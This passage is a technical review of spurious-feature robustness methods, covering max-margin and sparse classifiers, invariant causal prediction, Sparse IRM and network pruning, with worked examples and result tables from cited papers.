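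In simulations with environments of 800 and 100 examples, five established methods for learning invariant classifiers improved robust accuracy when the dimension d was small. Once d exceeded roughly 100, they began to fit all the training data, and their robust accuracy fell toward that of ordinary training. μ_sp was only twice as long as μ_inv in these simulations, so this failure can occur well outside the proved range. The two-stage method still worked as d grew.

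Wald and colleagues also trained classifiers on Waterbirds, using random features built on a pretrained network. They added a penalty on the difference in false-negative rate between water and land backgrounds. Under ordinary training, the penalty stopped reducing this difference at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every training point. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced it by about 20 percent on average, regardless of the number of features.

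### What the theorem means for sparse and soft margins

The theorem holds however w is chosen, so a sparse hard-margin classifier also fails if its normalized margin reaches γ. So does the L1 classifier if its margin, measured with the L2 norm, is large enough.

In this model, a tight sparsity limit also discards most of the invariant signal, because μ_inv points in a random direction and the signal is spread thinly across the coordinates. The proof requires r_inv² to be at most 1/(64N). Under that condition, a classifier limited to N coordinates chosen in advance is at most about 55 percent accurate, even if it aligns with μ_inv as closely as possible. Choosing coordinates from the data is also unreliable, because the noise in each coordinate's training average is typically at least eight times as large as the invariant signal.

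Sparsity can help if the signals line up with the axes. Suppose μ_inv lies along one coordinate and μ_sp along another, and the noise in any single coordinate is small. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires random directions. The invariant coordinate has a margin of about r_inv. The spurious coordinate has a margin of about θ₂r_sp, set by the second environment, where its signal is weaker. The 1-sparse hard-margin classifier therefore uses the invariant coordinate when θ₂ is below r_inv/r_sp and the spurious coordinate when θ₂ is above it. If μ_sp is nine times as long as μ_inv, the threshold is one ninth, so the classifier uses the invariant coordinate only if the spurious signal almost disappears in the second environment.

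The theorem can still apply when a soft margin permits training errors. When C is so small that every point stays inside the margin, the soft-margin weight vector is C times the sum of yx over the training points. It points in the same direction as the average of yx, which separates the data with enough margin for the theorem to apply. Larger values of C change the direction very little in this model because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so every point gets about the same coefficient.

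With the simulation values and θ₂ = 0, the average is about μ_inv + 0.89μ_sp plus noise. Since μ_sp is twice as long as μ_inv, the spurious term contributes about 3.6 times as much to the score as the invariant term when θ = 1. If θ falls to −1, most predictions are wrong.

When the signals line up with the axes, a soft margin can do worse than a hard one. With a small C, the 1-sparse soft-margin classifier chooses the coordinate whose product with the label has the largest average. In the simulated proportions, this is the spurious coordinate, whose average is 0.89r_sp, compared with r_inv for the invariant coordinate. A hard margin would choose the invariant coordinate. The two-stage method succeeds because it both tolerates training errors and uses the environment labels.

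A soft margin does help when the only difficulty is random label noise. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022) studies the L1 max-margin classifier on Gaussian features when the true rule is sparse and a constant fraction of the training labels is wrong. With n examples and d features, the classifier's prediction error shrinks only like 1/√(log(d/n)), which halves when d/n increases from 10 to 10,000. Regularized classifiers that do not fit every label have an error of order s log(d)/√n, where s is the number of features in the true rule.

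Even with perfect labels, the L1 max-margin classifier's error falls like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples. The sparsity of the true rule improves this rate by at most logarithmic factors, because the classifier overfits to points near the boundary. These results assume no distribution shift.

### Diversifying the spurious features

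Invariance methods try to discard spurious features, but *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that using more of them can also help, because different features lead to different mistakes. In its example, a dog with brown fur stands on grass. A model that relies partly on background predicts a cow, and a model that relies partly on fur predicts a camel. Averaging their outputs gives "dog" the highest score, because both models give it some support, while averaging halves the score of each wrong answer.

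The theory uses three classes, and in training every spurious feature matches the class. After the shift, each one independently keeps its match with probability 1 − p and otherwise indicates a class chosen at random, so p measures the size of the shift, not the agreement rate. A model that uses two invariant and three spurious features fails if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, and it fails half the time if two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other. Its error rate is therefore 5p³/27. The paper's proposition gives p³/9, which disagrees with the paper's own simulation. At p = 0.9, the model's accuracy is 86.5 percent, and averaging it with a second model that uses different features raises this to 97.3 percent.

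The benefit depends on how many invariant features come along with the spurious ones. For a model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, the paper shows that accuracy increases with

(1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s.

Combining two equally large models with no shared features multiplies this quantity by √2. But adding only spurious features lowers it until n_s reaches n_v/(1 − p), then raises it. With five invariant features and p = 0.9, this happens at 50 spurious features. At p = 1, the spurious features are pure noise, and adding more always lowers the quantity.

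The same paper tests the idea on MNIST digits surrounded by 32 colored patches. In one dataset, each patch has its own color code for the digit, and the codes fail independently in testing. In the other, all 32 patches are identical, so there is only one spurious feature. The table gives test accuracy in percent at p = 0.7:

| Networks averaged | 32 separate color features | One repeated color feature |
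|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 37.4 |

A classifier that used only the repeated color would be right 37 percent of the time, since the color stays correct with probability 0.3 and is correct by chance in a tenth of the remaining cases. The networks trained on one color feature therefore seem to have made almost no use of the digit. The networks with 32 features did better because the features rarely failed together, so their higher accuracy does not show that they used the digit's shape.

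The paper connects this to a common way of adapting CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The method averages the weights of the original model with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. The averaged model had a mean accuracy of 63.0 percent on five shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 58.1 percent for the original model and 53.8 percent for the fine-tuned one. It also correctly classified many pictures that both of the others got wrong, as the theory predicts when those two models' errors differ.

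These results concern average accuracy over random shifts. In the model they use, a spurious feature is never more likely to point to a particular wrong class than to the right one, so no shift reverses the correlation. The shared data model behaves the same way under a mild shift. If the agreement rate of its 400 spurious features falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the unrestricted classifier is still right more than 99.9 percent of the time. It fails when the rate falls to 0.5 or 0.3, as in the larger shifts considered earlier.

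### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like and chooses the class under which a new input is most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that this reduces reliance on spurious features because the model has to account for the whole input. An ordinary classifier can fit most training examples with a spurious feature, after which the loss gradients from those examples almost vanish and training does little to make it learn other features. In their measurements on text, the gradients from examples where the spurious feature predicts the label shrank quickly toward zero in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

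They trained diffusion models for images and a language model for text, and compared them with several kinds of ordinary classifier. All models started from scratch, and the researchers chose settings without using information about the shift. The table shows accuracy in percent on the worst group or on data from a new source:

| Benchmark | Standard training | Best other method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
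| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The gain sometimes came with lower in-distribution accuracy. On CivilComments, this was 79.8 percent for the generative classifier and 90.6 percent for standard training. In a further comparison on that dataset, with the same architecture and number of parameters, the generative model reached 61.4 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 35.7 percent for the ordinary classifier. Training the ordinary classifier to also model the text, without conditioning on the label, made no difference.

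In a linear experiment closer to the max-margin question, Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, which approaches the max-margin solution, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian with the same covariance to each class. Their data had an invariant feature with mean y and standard deviation 0.15, a spurious feature equal to yB 90 percent of the time and −yB otherwise, and 1,024 noise features. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression used it heavily until it had thousands of examples.

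The LDA formula explains the difference. When features are independent within each class, LDA weights each one by the gap between its class means divided by its within-class variance. For B = 1 and unlimited data, this gives 2/0.0225, or about 89, for the invariant feature and 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, for the spurious one. If the invariant feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight drops to about 5.6, not much above the spurious feature's. At that noise level, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

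LDA therefore models every feature but favors the most consistent ones, which makes it closer to a sparse classifier than to one that spreads weight evenly. In the mirrored example, the spurious feature never varies within a class during training, so LDA would give it almost all the weight and fail along with the 1-sparse classifier. Li and colleagues' linear result depends on their assumption that the invariant feature is the most consistent predictor.

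### When more features help

A sparse classifier works better when one or a few coordinates hold an invariant signal more reliable than any spurious feature, and the shift may erase or reverse the spurious correlations. Spreading the weight works better when the invariant signal is spread over many features. It can also work when the spurious features keep part of their correlation with the label, provided they fail separately.

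Having many background features helps a classifier much more when they fail independently than when they fail together. Suppose each of 400 background features agrees with the label 60 percent of the time after a shift. If they fail independently, a majority vote is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If instead the whole background matches the animal in 60 percent of the pictures and contradicts it in the rest, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single feature. Moving a cow from a pasture to a beach changes the ground, the light and the horizon together, so many background features may protect a classifier little better than one.

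## What theory says about choosing the weights to keep

Even when a few invariant features would make the best classifier, training may not find them. The search may take too long, or the training data may barely distinguish the invariant weight from the spurious ones. Data from several environments can reveal the difference, but searching for features with a stable relation to the label is even harder.

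### Finding the best few features

Trying every set of k features to find the best one takes too long when there are many features. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that minimizing squared error plus a fixed penalty for each nonzero weight is NP-hard, as is the same problem with other convex losses. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Practical methods therefore give up either speed or the guarantee of finding the best set.

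A small regression example shows how they differ. This example and the other checks below are direct calculations, not results from the papers. Let the label be y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent features of the animal, each with variance 1. A background feature x₃, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The best pair of features is x₁ and x₂, which fit the label exactly.

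An L1 penalty makes the problem convex and fast to solve, but here it never selects x₁ and x₂ alone. Suppose only those two features had weight, and the penalty λ shrank both weights to 1 − λ. The leftover error λ(x₁ + x₂) would have a covariance of 1.2λ with x₃. Any feature whose covariance with the error exceeds λ receives weight, so x₃ does too, however small the penalty. Gu and colleagues explain that, in general, L1 regression's prediction error shrinks like 1/√n with n examples, and like 1/n if no small group of features is close to redundant. Selecting exactly the right features requires a much stricter condition.

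Greedy selection adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most. It takes x₃ first, because x₃ has the highest correlation with the label. With k = 2, that leaves room for only one animal clue, and 22 percent of the label's variance remains unexplained. For regression without noise, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy selection finds a k-sparse rule if every pair of features has a correlation below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 2 that limit is one third, well below 0.6.

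Iterative hard thresholding takes a gradient step on all the weights, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, then repeats. With k = 2 and a standard step size, it also ends up keeping x₃ and one animal clue. With k = 3, it reaches the exact solution, and the weight on x₃ goes to zero. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (Du and Banerjee, 2025) builds on the method's guarantees for sparse regression, which typically allow more nonzero weights than the true rule has.

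Mixed-integer search enforces the exact limit. It gives each feature a switch z that is 0 or 1, requires |w| ≤ Mz for a large enough constant M, and allows at most k switches to be 1. A solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives a convex problem and an upper bound on the best margin. It then fixes switches one by one and discards any branch whose bound is worse than a solution it already has. The answer is provably the best if the solver finishes, and if it stops early, the bound shows how much better another support could be. In the worst case, the solver must examine almost every support.

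The first bound is weak when the data contain a block of spurious features. In the earlier example with 400 spurious features and 1,000 training points, if k = 4 and M = 1, allowing fractional switches limits ‖w‖₁ to 4. The unrestricted classifier meets this limit once its weights are scaled so that y(w·x) ≥ 1. The bound therefore equals that classifier's margin, which is at least about 5.1, while the best 4-sparse margin is 1. The inequality ‖w‖₁ ≤ √k‖w‖₂ gives a tighter bound on the margin of any k-sparse classifier: √k times the L1 max-margin, or 2 in this example.

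However, computation is not the main obstacle in the shared data model. A search over single features finds the invariant one in 401 steps, and the L1 max-margin problem is a linear program. When k is too large, greedy selection even does better than exact search, because it stops after choosing the invariant feature, when no single spurious feature raises the margin. An exact search with k = 101 also finds a group of spurious features that together raise the margin.

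### Sparse rules from corrupted data

*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) extends the L1 approach to training data that an adversary has partly replaced. The paper assumes that a linear rule with at most s nonzero weights labels every clean example correctly, with a margin. With a small probability, the learner instead receives an example whose features and label the adversary has chosen freely.

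Their algorithm has three steps:

- It discards examples with an unusually large value in any coordinate.
- It gives the remaining examples weights between 0 and 1, so that no sparse direction has too much variance.
- It minimizes the hinge loss, a penalty on points with too small a margin, subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ √s.

If the clean data form suitably concentrated clusters, the number of examples needed grows like s² times a power of log d, where d is the number of features. Earlier algorithms that tolerated a constant rate of malicious noise needed a number of examples at least proportional to d. The proof covers noise rates up to 2⁻³², about one example in 4.3 billion, so most real training sets that met this limit would contain no corrupted examples. Zeng and Shen did not try to optimize the constant.

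The theorem bounds the error on clean data from the training distribution, where a spurious feature does help predict the label. In the shared data model, the final step can even lose the protection of an exact sparsity limit. With s = 25, the L1 limit is 5. A classifier that spreads its weight evenly over all 400 spurious features can satisfy both limits and reach y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training point, which gives it zero hinge loss, the same as the invariant feature.

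### What biased data show about each weight

Park and colleagues ask whether pruning on biased data can find the spurious weights. They start from a trained linear classifier in the shared data model. A random mask keeps the invariant weight with probability π_inv and the i-th spurious weight with probability πᵢ, and sets the weights it doesn't keep to zero. Pruning adjusts these probabilities to reduce the training error, while the weights stay fixed.

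Let αᵢ be the i-th spurious weight divided by the invariant weight. Their Theorem 1 bounds the training error by

2 exp(−2(π_inv + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²)),

and the error on test data with p = ½ by

2 exp(−2π_inv² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²)).

Both bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality. The expression in the first numerator is the average of y times the score, in units of the invariant weight. The classifier makes a mistake only if y times the score falls below zero. At p = ½, the spurious terms average to zero and disappear from the numerator.

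When every αᵢ is positive, raising the probability of keeping any spurious weight lowers the training bound but does not change the test bound. Park and colleagues conclude that pruning on biased data tends to preserve spurious weights and that a gap between training and test performance is unavoidable after finite training time.

The theorem doesn't prove this, because both expressions are only upper bounds. With 15 spurious features, p = 0.9, and every spurious weight equal to the invariant weight, the training bound is 0.8 percent if the mask keeps everything. If the mask keeps only the invariant weight, the bound is 194 percent, although that classifier makes no errors. Even if all the spurious weights were zero, both bounds would be 27 percent.

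The exact error rates support a narrower version of the conclusion. With all 16 weights, the classifier misclassifies about 2 in 100,000 training examples. Dropping one spurious weight hardly changes that rate, and dropping the invariant weight raises it to about 3 in 100,000. Detecting the difference would take tens of thousands of examples. After a shift to p = ½, however, the full classifier is wrong 40 percent of the time.

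The biased data contain enough information to identify the invariant feature. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature makes no errors, while one that uses only a single spurious feature errs on 10 percent of examples, so a few dozen examples are usually enough to tell the features apart. Building a classifier up from single features therefore works, but removing weights one at a time from a full classifier doesn't. Random masks also favor the spurious weights early on. If a mask keeps the invariant weight half the time, removing all the spurious weights raises the training error from almost zero to 25 percent, because half of the masked classifiers then have no weights left.

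In the earlier simulation by Park and colleagues, 15 spurious weights grew almost as large as the invariant one. This confirms that ordinary training can produce the conditions under which pruning is difficult, but the simulation didn't test pruning itself.

### Adding counterexamples

Theorem 2 changes the training data. With probability φ, a spurious feature takes the value opposite to the label, and otherwise it agrees with the label at the original rate p. Its overall agreement rate is then p(1 − φ), which falls to ½ when

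φ = 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.9, this requires a φ of about 0.44. The training bound then equals the test bound, and neither depends on whether the mask keeps the spurious weights, so the bound gives no reason to keep or drop them. The pruning algorithm of Park and colleagues has a separate sparsity penalty that encourages the mask to drop weights.

The effect is again stronger in the exact error rates than in the bounds. In the example with 15 spurious features, the full classifier now errs on 40 percent of the training examples. Dropping one spurious weight reduces this to 39.5 percent, while dropping the invariant weight raises it to 50 percent. Dropping all 15 spurious weights reduces it to zero. With counterexamples, a few hundred examples are therefore enough to detect a difference that would otherwise be about one or two errors in 100,000.

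The theorem treats each feature separately, but in a real counterexample the whole background usually conflicts with the label. If all 15 spurious features contradict the label together in 44 percent of examples, a full classifier with equal weights gets all of those examples wrong, so dropping the spurious weights still reduces the training error.

Real datasets may contain few counterexamples. In the most biased of the Colored MNIST datasets that Park and colleagues built, 249 of the 55,000 digits conflict with the color code. Balancing them against the digits that match the code requires counting each conflicting digit about 220 times. This weighting changes an average error or loss, but it adds no images and does not change a hard-margin classifier.

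The same researchers also use the distances between examples to choose which weights to keep. With 15 spurious features and p = 0.9, two training examples of the same class have an expected cosine similarity of 0.66, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The expected similarity between a training example and a test example of the same class, drawn with p = ½, is only 0.06. Keeping only the invariant feature raises both to 1. Their pruning loss therefore also favors masks that bring counterexamples closer to other examples of their class.

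### Testing feature sets across environments

A different test uses data from several environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for a set of features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The set of the label's direct causes passes this test if the label responds to them in the same way everywhere, even if the environments differ in other ways. Ordinary background features usually fail.

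Invariant causal prediction goes through every subset of features. For each one, it predicts the label by linear regression and tests whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in all environments. It then returns the features that belong to every subset that passed. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, then with a probability of at least 95 percent, the result contains only direct causes. This is because the set of direct causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it passes, every returned feature must belong to it.

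The drawback of this guarantee is that the method may return no features. In the shared data model, suppose p is 0.7 in one environment and 0.9 in another, and both labels are equally common in each. The empty set then passes because the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the intersection is empty. If cows instead make up half the pictures in one environment and 70 percent in the other, the empty set fails. Every set that contains the invariant feature still passes, and sets of only spurious features fail given enough data, so the method returns exactly the invariant feature. With a single environment, the method always returns the empty set if the tests make no mistakes.

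Peters and colleagues also give conditions under which the method finds all the direct causes, given unlimited data. One condition is that each feature has an environment where only that feature is fixed, at a value different from its usual average. In some cases, a single intervention on the right feature is enough.

Sparsity shortens the search. If at most s of the d features are direct causes, the method needs to test only subsets of up to s features, and the number of these subsets grows like dˢ. An L1 regression on the pooled data can first reduce d. L1 penalties tend to admit extra features, but this is harmless here because the screening step only has to keep the true causes. If screening loses a true cause at most 5 percent of the time, the overall guarantee falls from 95 to 90 percent.

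*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate tests with one objective. It adds up the squared errors from all the environments and penalizes any selected feature that correlates with the remaining error in any one of them. The squared-error term discourages selecting no features. With a large enough penalty and unlimited data, the minimum is the true rule, provided that adding any feature correlated with the label's noise makes the best predictor differ between environments. An additional penalty for each nonzero weight lets the method select the right features even when they are few among very many candidates. Guaranteeing that the minimum is found still requires an exhaustive search.

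### The cost of searching for invariance

Gu and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. Even given the exact covariances in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. The problem stays hard when the data determine the right set. If P ≠ NP, as is usually conjectured, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in every case. Ordinary sparse regression is easier in this respect because, with an L1 penalty, it can predict well without selecting exactly the right features.

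Two environments may also be too few to identify the invariant feature. In one of their examples, the label y is the invariant feature plus noise, each with variance ½. The spurious feature is y/2 plus noise of variance 1 in the first environment and 2y plus the same noise in the second. Predicting y from the spurious feature gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, so the feature passes a test that compares only coefficients. A test that also compares the variance of the prediction errors would reject it, because that variance is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. Comparing coefficients would be enough if there were a third environment where the spurious feature is y plus the same noise, because the coefficient there would be 0.5.

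As a compromise, Gu and colleagues propose an L1 penalty that is larger for features whose inclusion makes the best predictor vary across environments. They calculate each feature's penalty from feature sets up to a chosen size. Small sets are enough to recover the true rule if the variables have a suitably simple structure, while larger sets require weaker assumptions but more computing time. Raising the overall penalty moves the solution gradually from the most predictive rule to the invariant one. This is useful because a background feature may still help if the next environment resembles the old ones.

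### Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization

Zhou and colleagues limit the number of features and penalize unstable ones. For a given set of features, their objective is the total squared error in two environments plus λ times the reduction in that error from fitting separate weights in each environment. Apart from sampling error, the penalty is zero when the same weights are best in both environments.

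Their Proposition 1 and Corollary 1 are the failure results described earlier, for models with more features than training examples. The penalty fails because such a model can fit every label exactly. Its error is then zero in both environments, so separate weights can't reduce it.

Theorem 1 guarantees that, among sets of at most k features (K in the paper's notation), the invariant set has the lowest loss if there are enough examples and k equals the true number of invariant features. The constants in the required sample size grow roughly as k² or slightly faster. The theorem also assumes that each invariant feature explains at least a minimum share of the label's variance and that each spurious feature's noise differs between the environments by at least a minimum amount. The proof uses these quantities to set λ, but they are unknown in practice. If k is smaller than the number of invariant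 features, the full invariant set can't be selected.

### Do spurious features exceed the budget?

Zhou and colleagues give an informal reason why the limit works. Spurious and random features greatly outnumber invariant ones, so a small subnetwork can't include them all and must rely on the invariant features to reduce its loss. But a subnetwork that excludes most spurious features can still include one or two, and these may predict the label better than the invariant features do.

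Their own data model provides an example. In the published version, each spurious feature is the label plus noise, and only the size of the noise differs between environments. Suppose the label is the sum of one invariant feature with variance 1 and noise with variance 1. A spurious feature's own noise has variance 0.1 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. With k = 1 and unlimited data, the invariant feature leaves a total squared error of 2 across the two environments. The spurious feature leaves only 0.44, so a sparse method without the penalty selects it.

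The penalty can reverse this choice only if λ is large. Separate weights for the two environments would reduce the spurious feature's total error by about 0.016, so λ must exceed 98 for the invariant feature to have the lower loss. The number of other spurious features does not affect this calculation.

The proof of Theorem 1 uses the same logic to rule out sets that contain a spurious feature, because their best weights differ between environments. It also rules out sets that replace invariant features with random ones, because these explain less of the label. The limit on the number of features excludes sets large enough to fit the training noise exactly and make the penalty zero. In the Colored MNIST tests of Zhou and colleagues, sparsity without the penalty left accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

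Even the combination can select a spurious feature when the assumptions about such features fail. In Gu and colleagues' example with factors of ½ and 2, both features have zero penalty and the same total squared error, so the objective is tied when k = 1. If the invariant feature explained 40 percent of the label's variance instead of half, the spurious feature would have the lower loss at every value of λ.

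### A corrected theorem and a faster method

Du and Banerjee found an error in the proof of Theorem 1. The proof treated two measures of sampling error as equal, but in a finite sample they aren't equal for every feature set, so it omitted a term. Their corrected theorem allows any number of environments and lets spurious features differ in how strongly they depend on the label. The required number of examples per environment is still logarithmic in the total number of features and polynomial in the number of invariant ones. They also show that sparse training without the penalty can't isolate the invariant features in this model, even with unlimited data.

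The corrected theorem still involves comparing all feature sets of the allowed size. Du and Banerjee apply a faster method, iterative hard thresholding, to the squared error plus a penalty on the size of its gradient in each environment. They bound the distance between the resulting weights and the best invariant ones by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second, a noise level divided by a measure of the loss's curvature, doesn't explicitly depend on the number of examples. Even when the weights are close to the best invariant ones, some spurious weights may not be zero.

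A fast method with such a guarantee is compatible with the hardness theorem of Gu and colleagues because the method applies to a narrower class of problems. Du and Banerjee assume that a spurious feature's coefficient on the label is the same in every environment and only its noise changes. This excludes the example with factors of ½ and 2, where the coefficient changes.

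## Experiments with pruned neural networks

Unlike a sparse linear classifier, a pruned neural network can still use every input feature. The larger networks that Park and colleagues prune have about 22 million weights. Removing 90 percent of them leaves about 2.2 million, or roughly 700 for each input value in a CIFAR10 image. The linear theorems don't cover this case, so the evidence comes from experiments. If a pruned network does better after a distribution shift, it may be because it has fewer weights or because of which weights the method removed.

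Most of the experiments use the mask search from Park and colleagues' linear analysis, which adjusts each weight's probability of being kept without changing the weight's value.

### Masks found with test-like data

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a network that relies on a spurious feature contains a subnetwork that doesn't. They built FullColoredMNIST, a ten-class task in which the digit is the invariant feature and its color is the spurious one. After training a network on biased images, they searched for a mask using images with the same distribution as the test data. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes these search images as balanced between colors and digits. The masked network recognized digits with high accuracy, although the spurious correlation badly hurt the full network's performance.

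The result shows that a biased network still carries information about the digit. But the search used balanced images to choose which weights to keep, so the result doesn't show that pruning alone would find that information.

A mask search is also a form of training. The network that Park and colleagues use for colored digits, modeled on that of Zhang and colleagues, has 1.3 million weights, and the search fits the balanced images by choosing whether to keep or remove each one. It might build a digit classifier from weights that never worked as one before. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from the search. Balanced data can also help a great deal without pruning, as the earlier experiments on retraining only the last layer showed.

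A mask chosen with unbiased data does not always give a good classifier. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) compare several methods on digits with two background colors, each correlated with the label in training. The full network's accuracy ranges from 5 percent when both colors conflict with the label to 100 percent when both agree. An earlier pruning method that uses unbiased data gets between 35 and 40 percent in all four combinations of agreement and conflict. Its subnetwork barely depends on the colors, but its average accuracy is only 36 percent, compared with 58 percent for the full network.

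### Modular Risk Minimization

Zhang and colleagues call their main claim the functional lottery ticket hypothesis. The original lottery ticket hypothesis says that a large network contains a small subnetwork that generalizes well on data like the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the full network contains a subnetwork that does better than the full network out of distribution. Their method for finding it, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), has three steps:

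- Train the full network.
- Search for a sparse mask.
- Return the remaining weights to their initial values and retrain them.

Zhang and colleagues use extra information about the test domain in the second step of their "oracle" runs, which test whether a good subnetwork exists. Their ordinary runs use only the training data, so they test whether someone could find such a subnetwork in practice.

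Park and colleagues ran the ordinary version of MRM on biased data and found almost no benefit. On each of two datasets, they tested four shares of counterexamples in the training data, from 0.5 to 5 percent. MRM's accuracy on balanced test data ranged from 1.4 percentage points below that of ordinary training to 1.9 points above it. With 0.5 percent counterexamples on Colored MNIST, for example, MRM scored 61.0 percent and ordinary training 62.4 percent.

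*Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a failure in a harder case, where the spurious feature predicts every training label. Each picture has two rows, and the bottom row contains the feature that the network should use. MRM's subnetworks did no better than chance when the spurious feature was no longer informative. The paper's explanation is that the full network had learned to ignore the bottom row completely, so it contained no unbiased subnetwork. But even if it had contained one, the training data would have provided no basis for preferring it in the search. An oracle search on the same network could distinguish between these explanations.

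### Sparsity combined with an invariance penalty

MRM does better when the training loss also penalizes features that are unstable across environments. Zhou and colleagues compare MRM with their own method, Sparse IRM, which limits the number of weights throughout training. IRM stands for invariant risk minimization, the approach of Arjovsky and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues argue that MRM prunes too late, because a network trained without a limit may already have lost the invariant features.

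They trained networks with three hidden layers on 50,000 Colored MNIST images from two environments. The color predicted the label in both, but the correlation reversed in the test data. The table shows test accuracy in percent as the hidden layers become wider:

| Method | 64 units | 160 | 256 | 390 | 512 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.9 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
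| Sparsity alone | 15.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 23.4 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| IRM with MRM | 62.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Trained without the spurious color | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

(Zhou and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some images, so even the networks in the last row stay below 75 percent.)

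Sparsity alone made almost no difference. At 640 units, it raised accuracy from 22.6 to 23.5 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes, so the sparse network still relied mostly on color. Adding sparsity to the invariance penalty raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points at the same width. This fits the linear theory, in which a large model can make the penalty useless by fitting every training label. Sparsity seems to help by keeping the penalty effective.

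With only 20,000 training images, overfitting was more severe, and IRM lost as much as 27 points between 160 and 640 units. Sparse IRM also beat MRM by more on a ten-class version of the task. With 50,000 images and 640 units, Sparse IRM scored 69.5 percent on that version, compared with 57.5 for IRM and 55.9 for MRM.

The same researchers trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize objects on colored backgrounds. Sparsity alone raised accuracy from 51.6 to 54.4 percent. IRM scored 72.5 percent. Adding MRM to IRM reduced this to 58.4 percent, while Sparse IRM reached 87.4 percent. Bayesian IRM, which counters overfitting without a sparsity limit, reached 78.1 percent. Part of Sparse IRM's improvement over IRM may therefore come from preventing overfitting in general, although sparsity worked better in this test.

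To check whether the networks had discarded the color, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the features that each method had learned. On test images, this network predicted the color correctly 89 percent of the time from IRM's features, 83 percent from MRM's and 50 percent from Sparse IRM's, which is no better than guessing. The first two results don't prove that the classifiers used the color, since the last layer can ignore a feature that the earlier layers compute. But if Sparse IRM's features contain no information about the color, its last layer can't use the color.

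Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy did not depend much on the exact sparsity limit. This makes the method easier to use than it would be if the limit had to equal the number of invariant features, as it does in their theorem.

### Sparsity or the choice of weights

Park and colleagues compared two ways of pruning at nearly the same sparsity. Their version of Corrupted CIFAR10 pairs each class with one kind of image damage, such as blur or frost, in all but 5 percent of the training pictures. GraSP, a standard method, chooses the weights before training so as to preserve the flow of gradients, without considering spurious features. The targeted method of Park and colleagues chooses them with a loss that emphasizes counterexamples. The table gives accuracy in percent, with balanced test data for the corrupted version:

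| Dataset | Full network | GraSP | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR10 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 60.2 |

GraSP removed 90.0 percent of the weights, and targeted pruning removed 90.4 percent on the corrupted data. Removing nine tenths of the weights therefore did not reduce the reliance on image damage by itself. (In their main results, Park and colleagues give 56.2 percent for targeted pruning with the same share of counterexamples. That is still more than 10 points above the full network.)

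But the two methods differ in more than their choice of weights. Targeted pruning prunes a trained network, then fine-tunes the remaining weights on data in which counterexamples are repeated many times. Such data can also help a full network.

An experiment on Colored MNIST with 1 percent counterexamples separates these effects better. All the pruned networks in the table use a mask chosen with extra weight on counterexamples, and the rows differ in how Park and colleagues fine-tuned the remaining weights. The similarity term rewards the network for representing examples of the same class alike when their colors differ. (The researchers used an optimizer that lowers accuracy overall, to make the differences clearer.)

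| Fine-tuning | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 43.1 | 50.3 |
| Extra weight on counterexamples | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Extra weight and similarity term | 79.3 | 88.0 |

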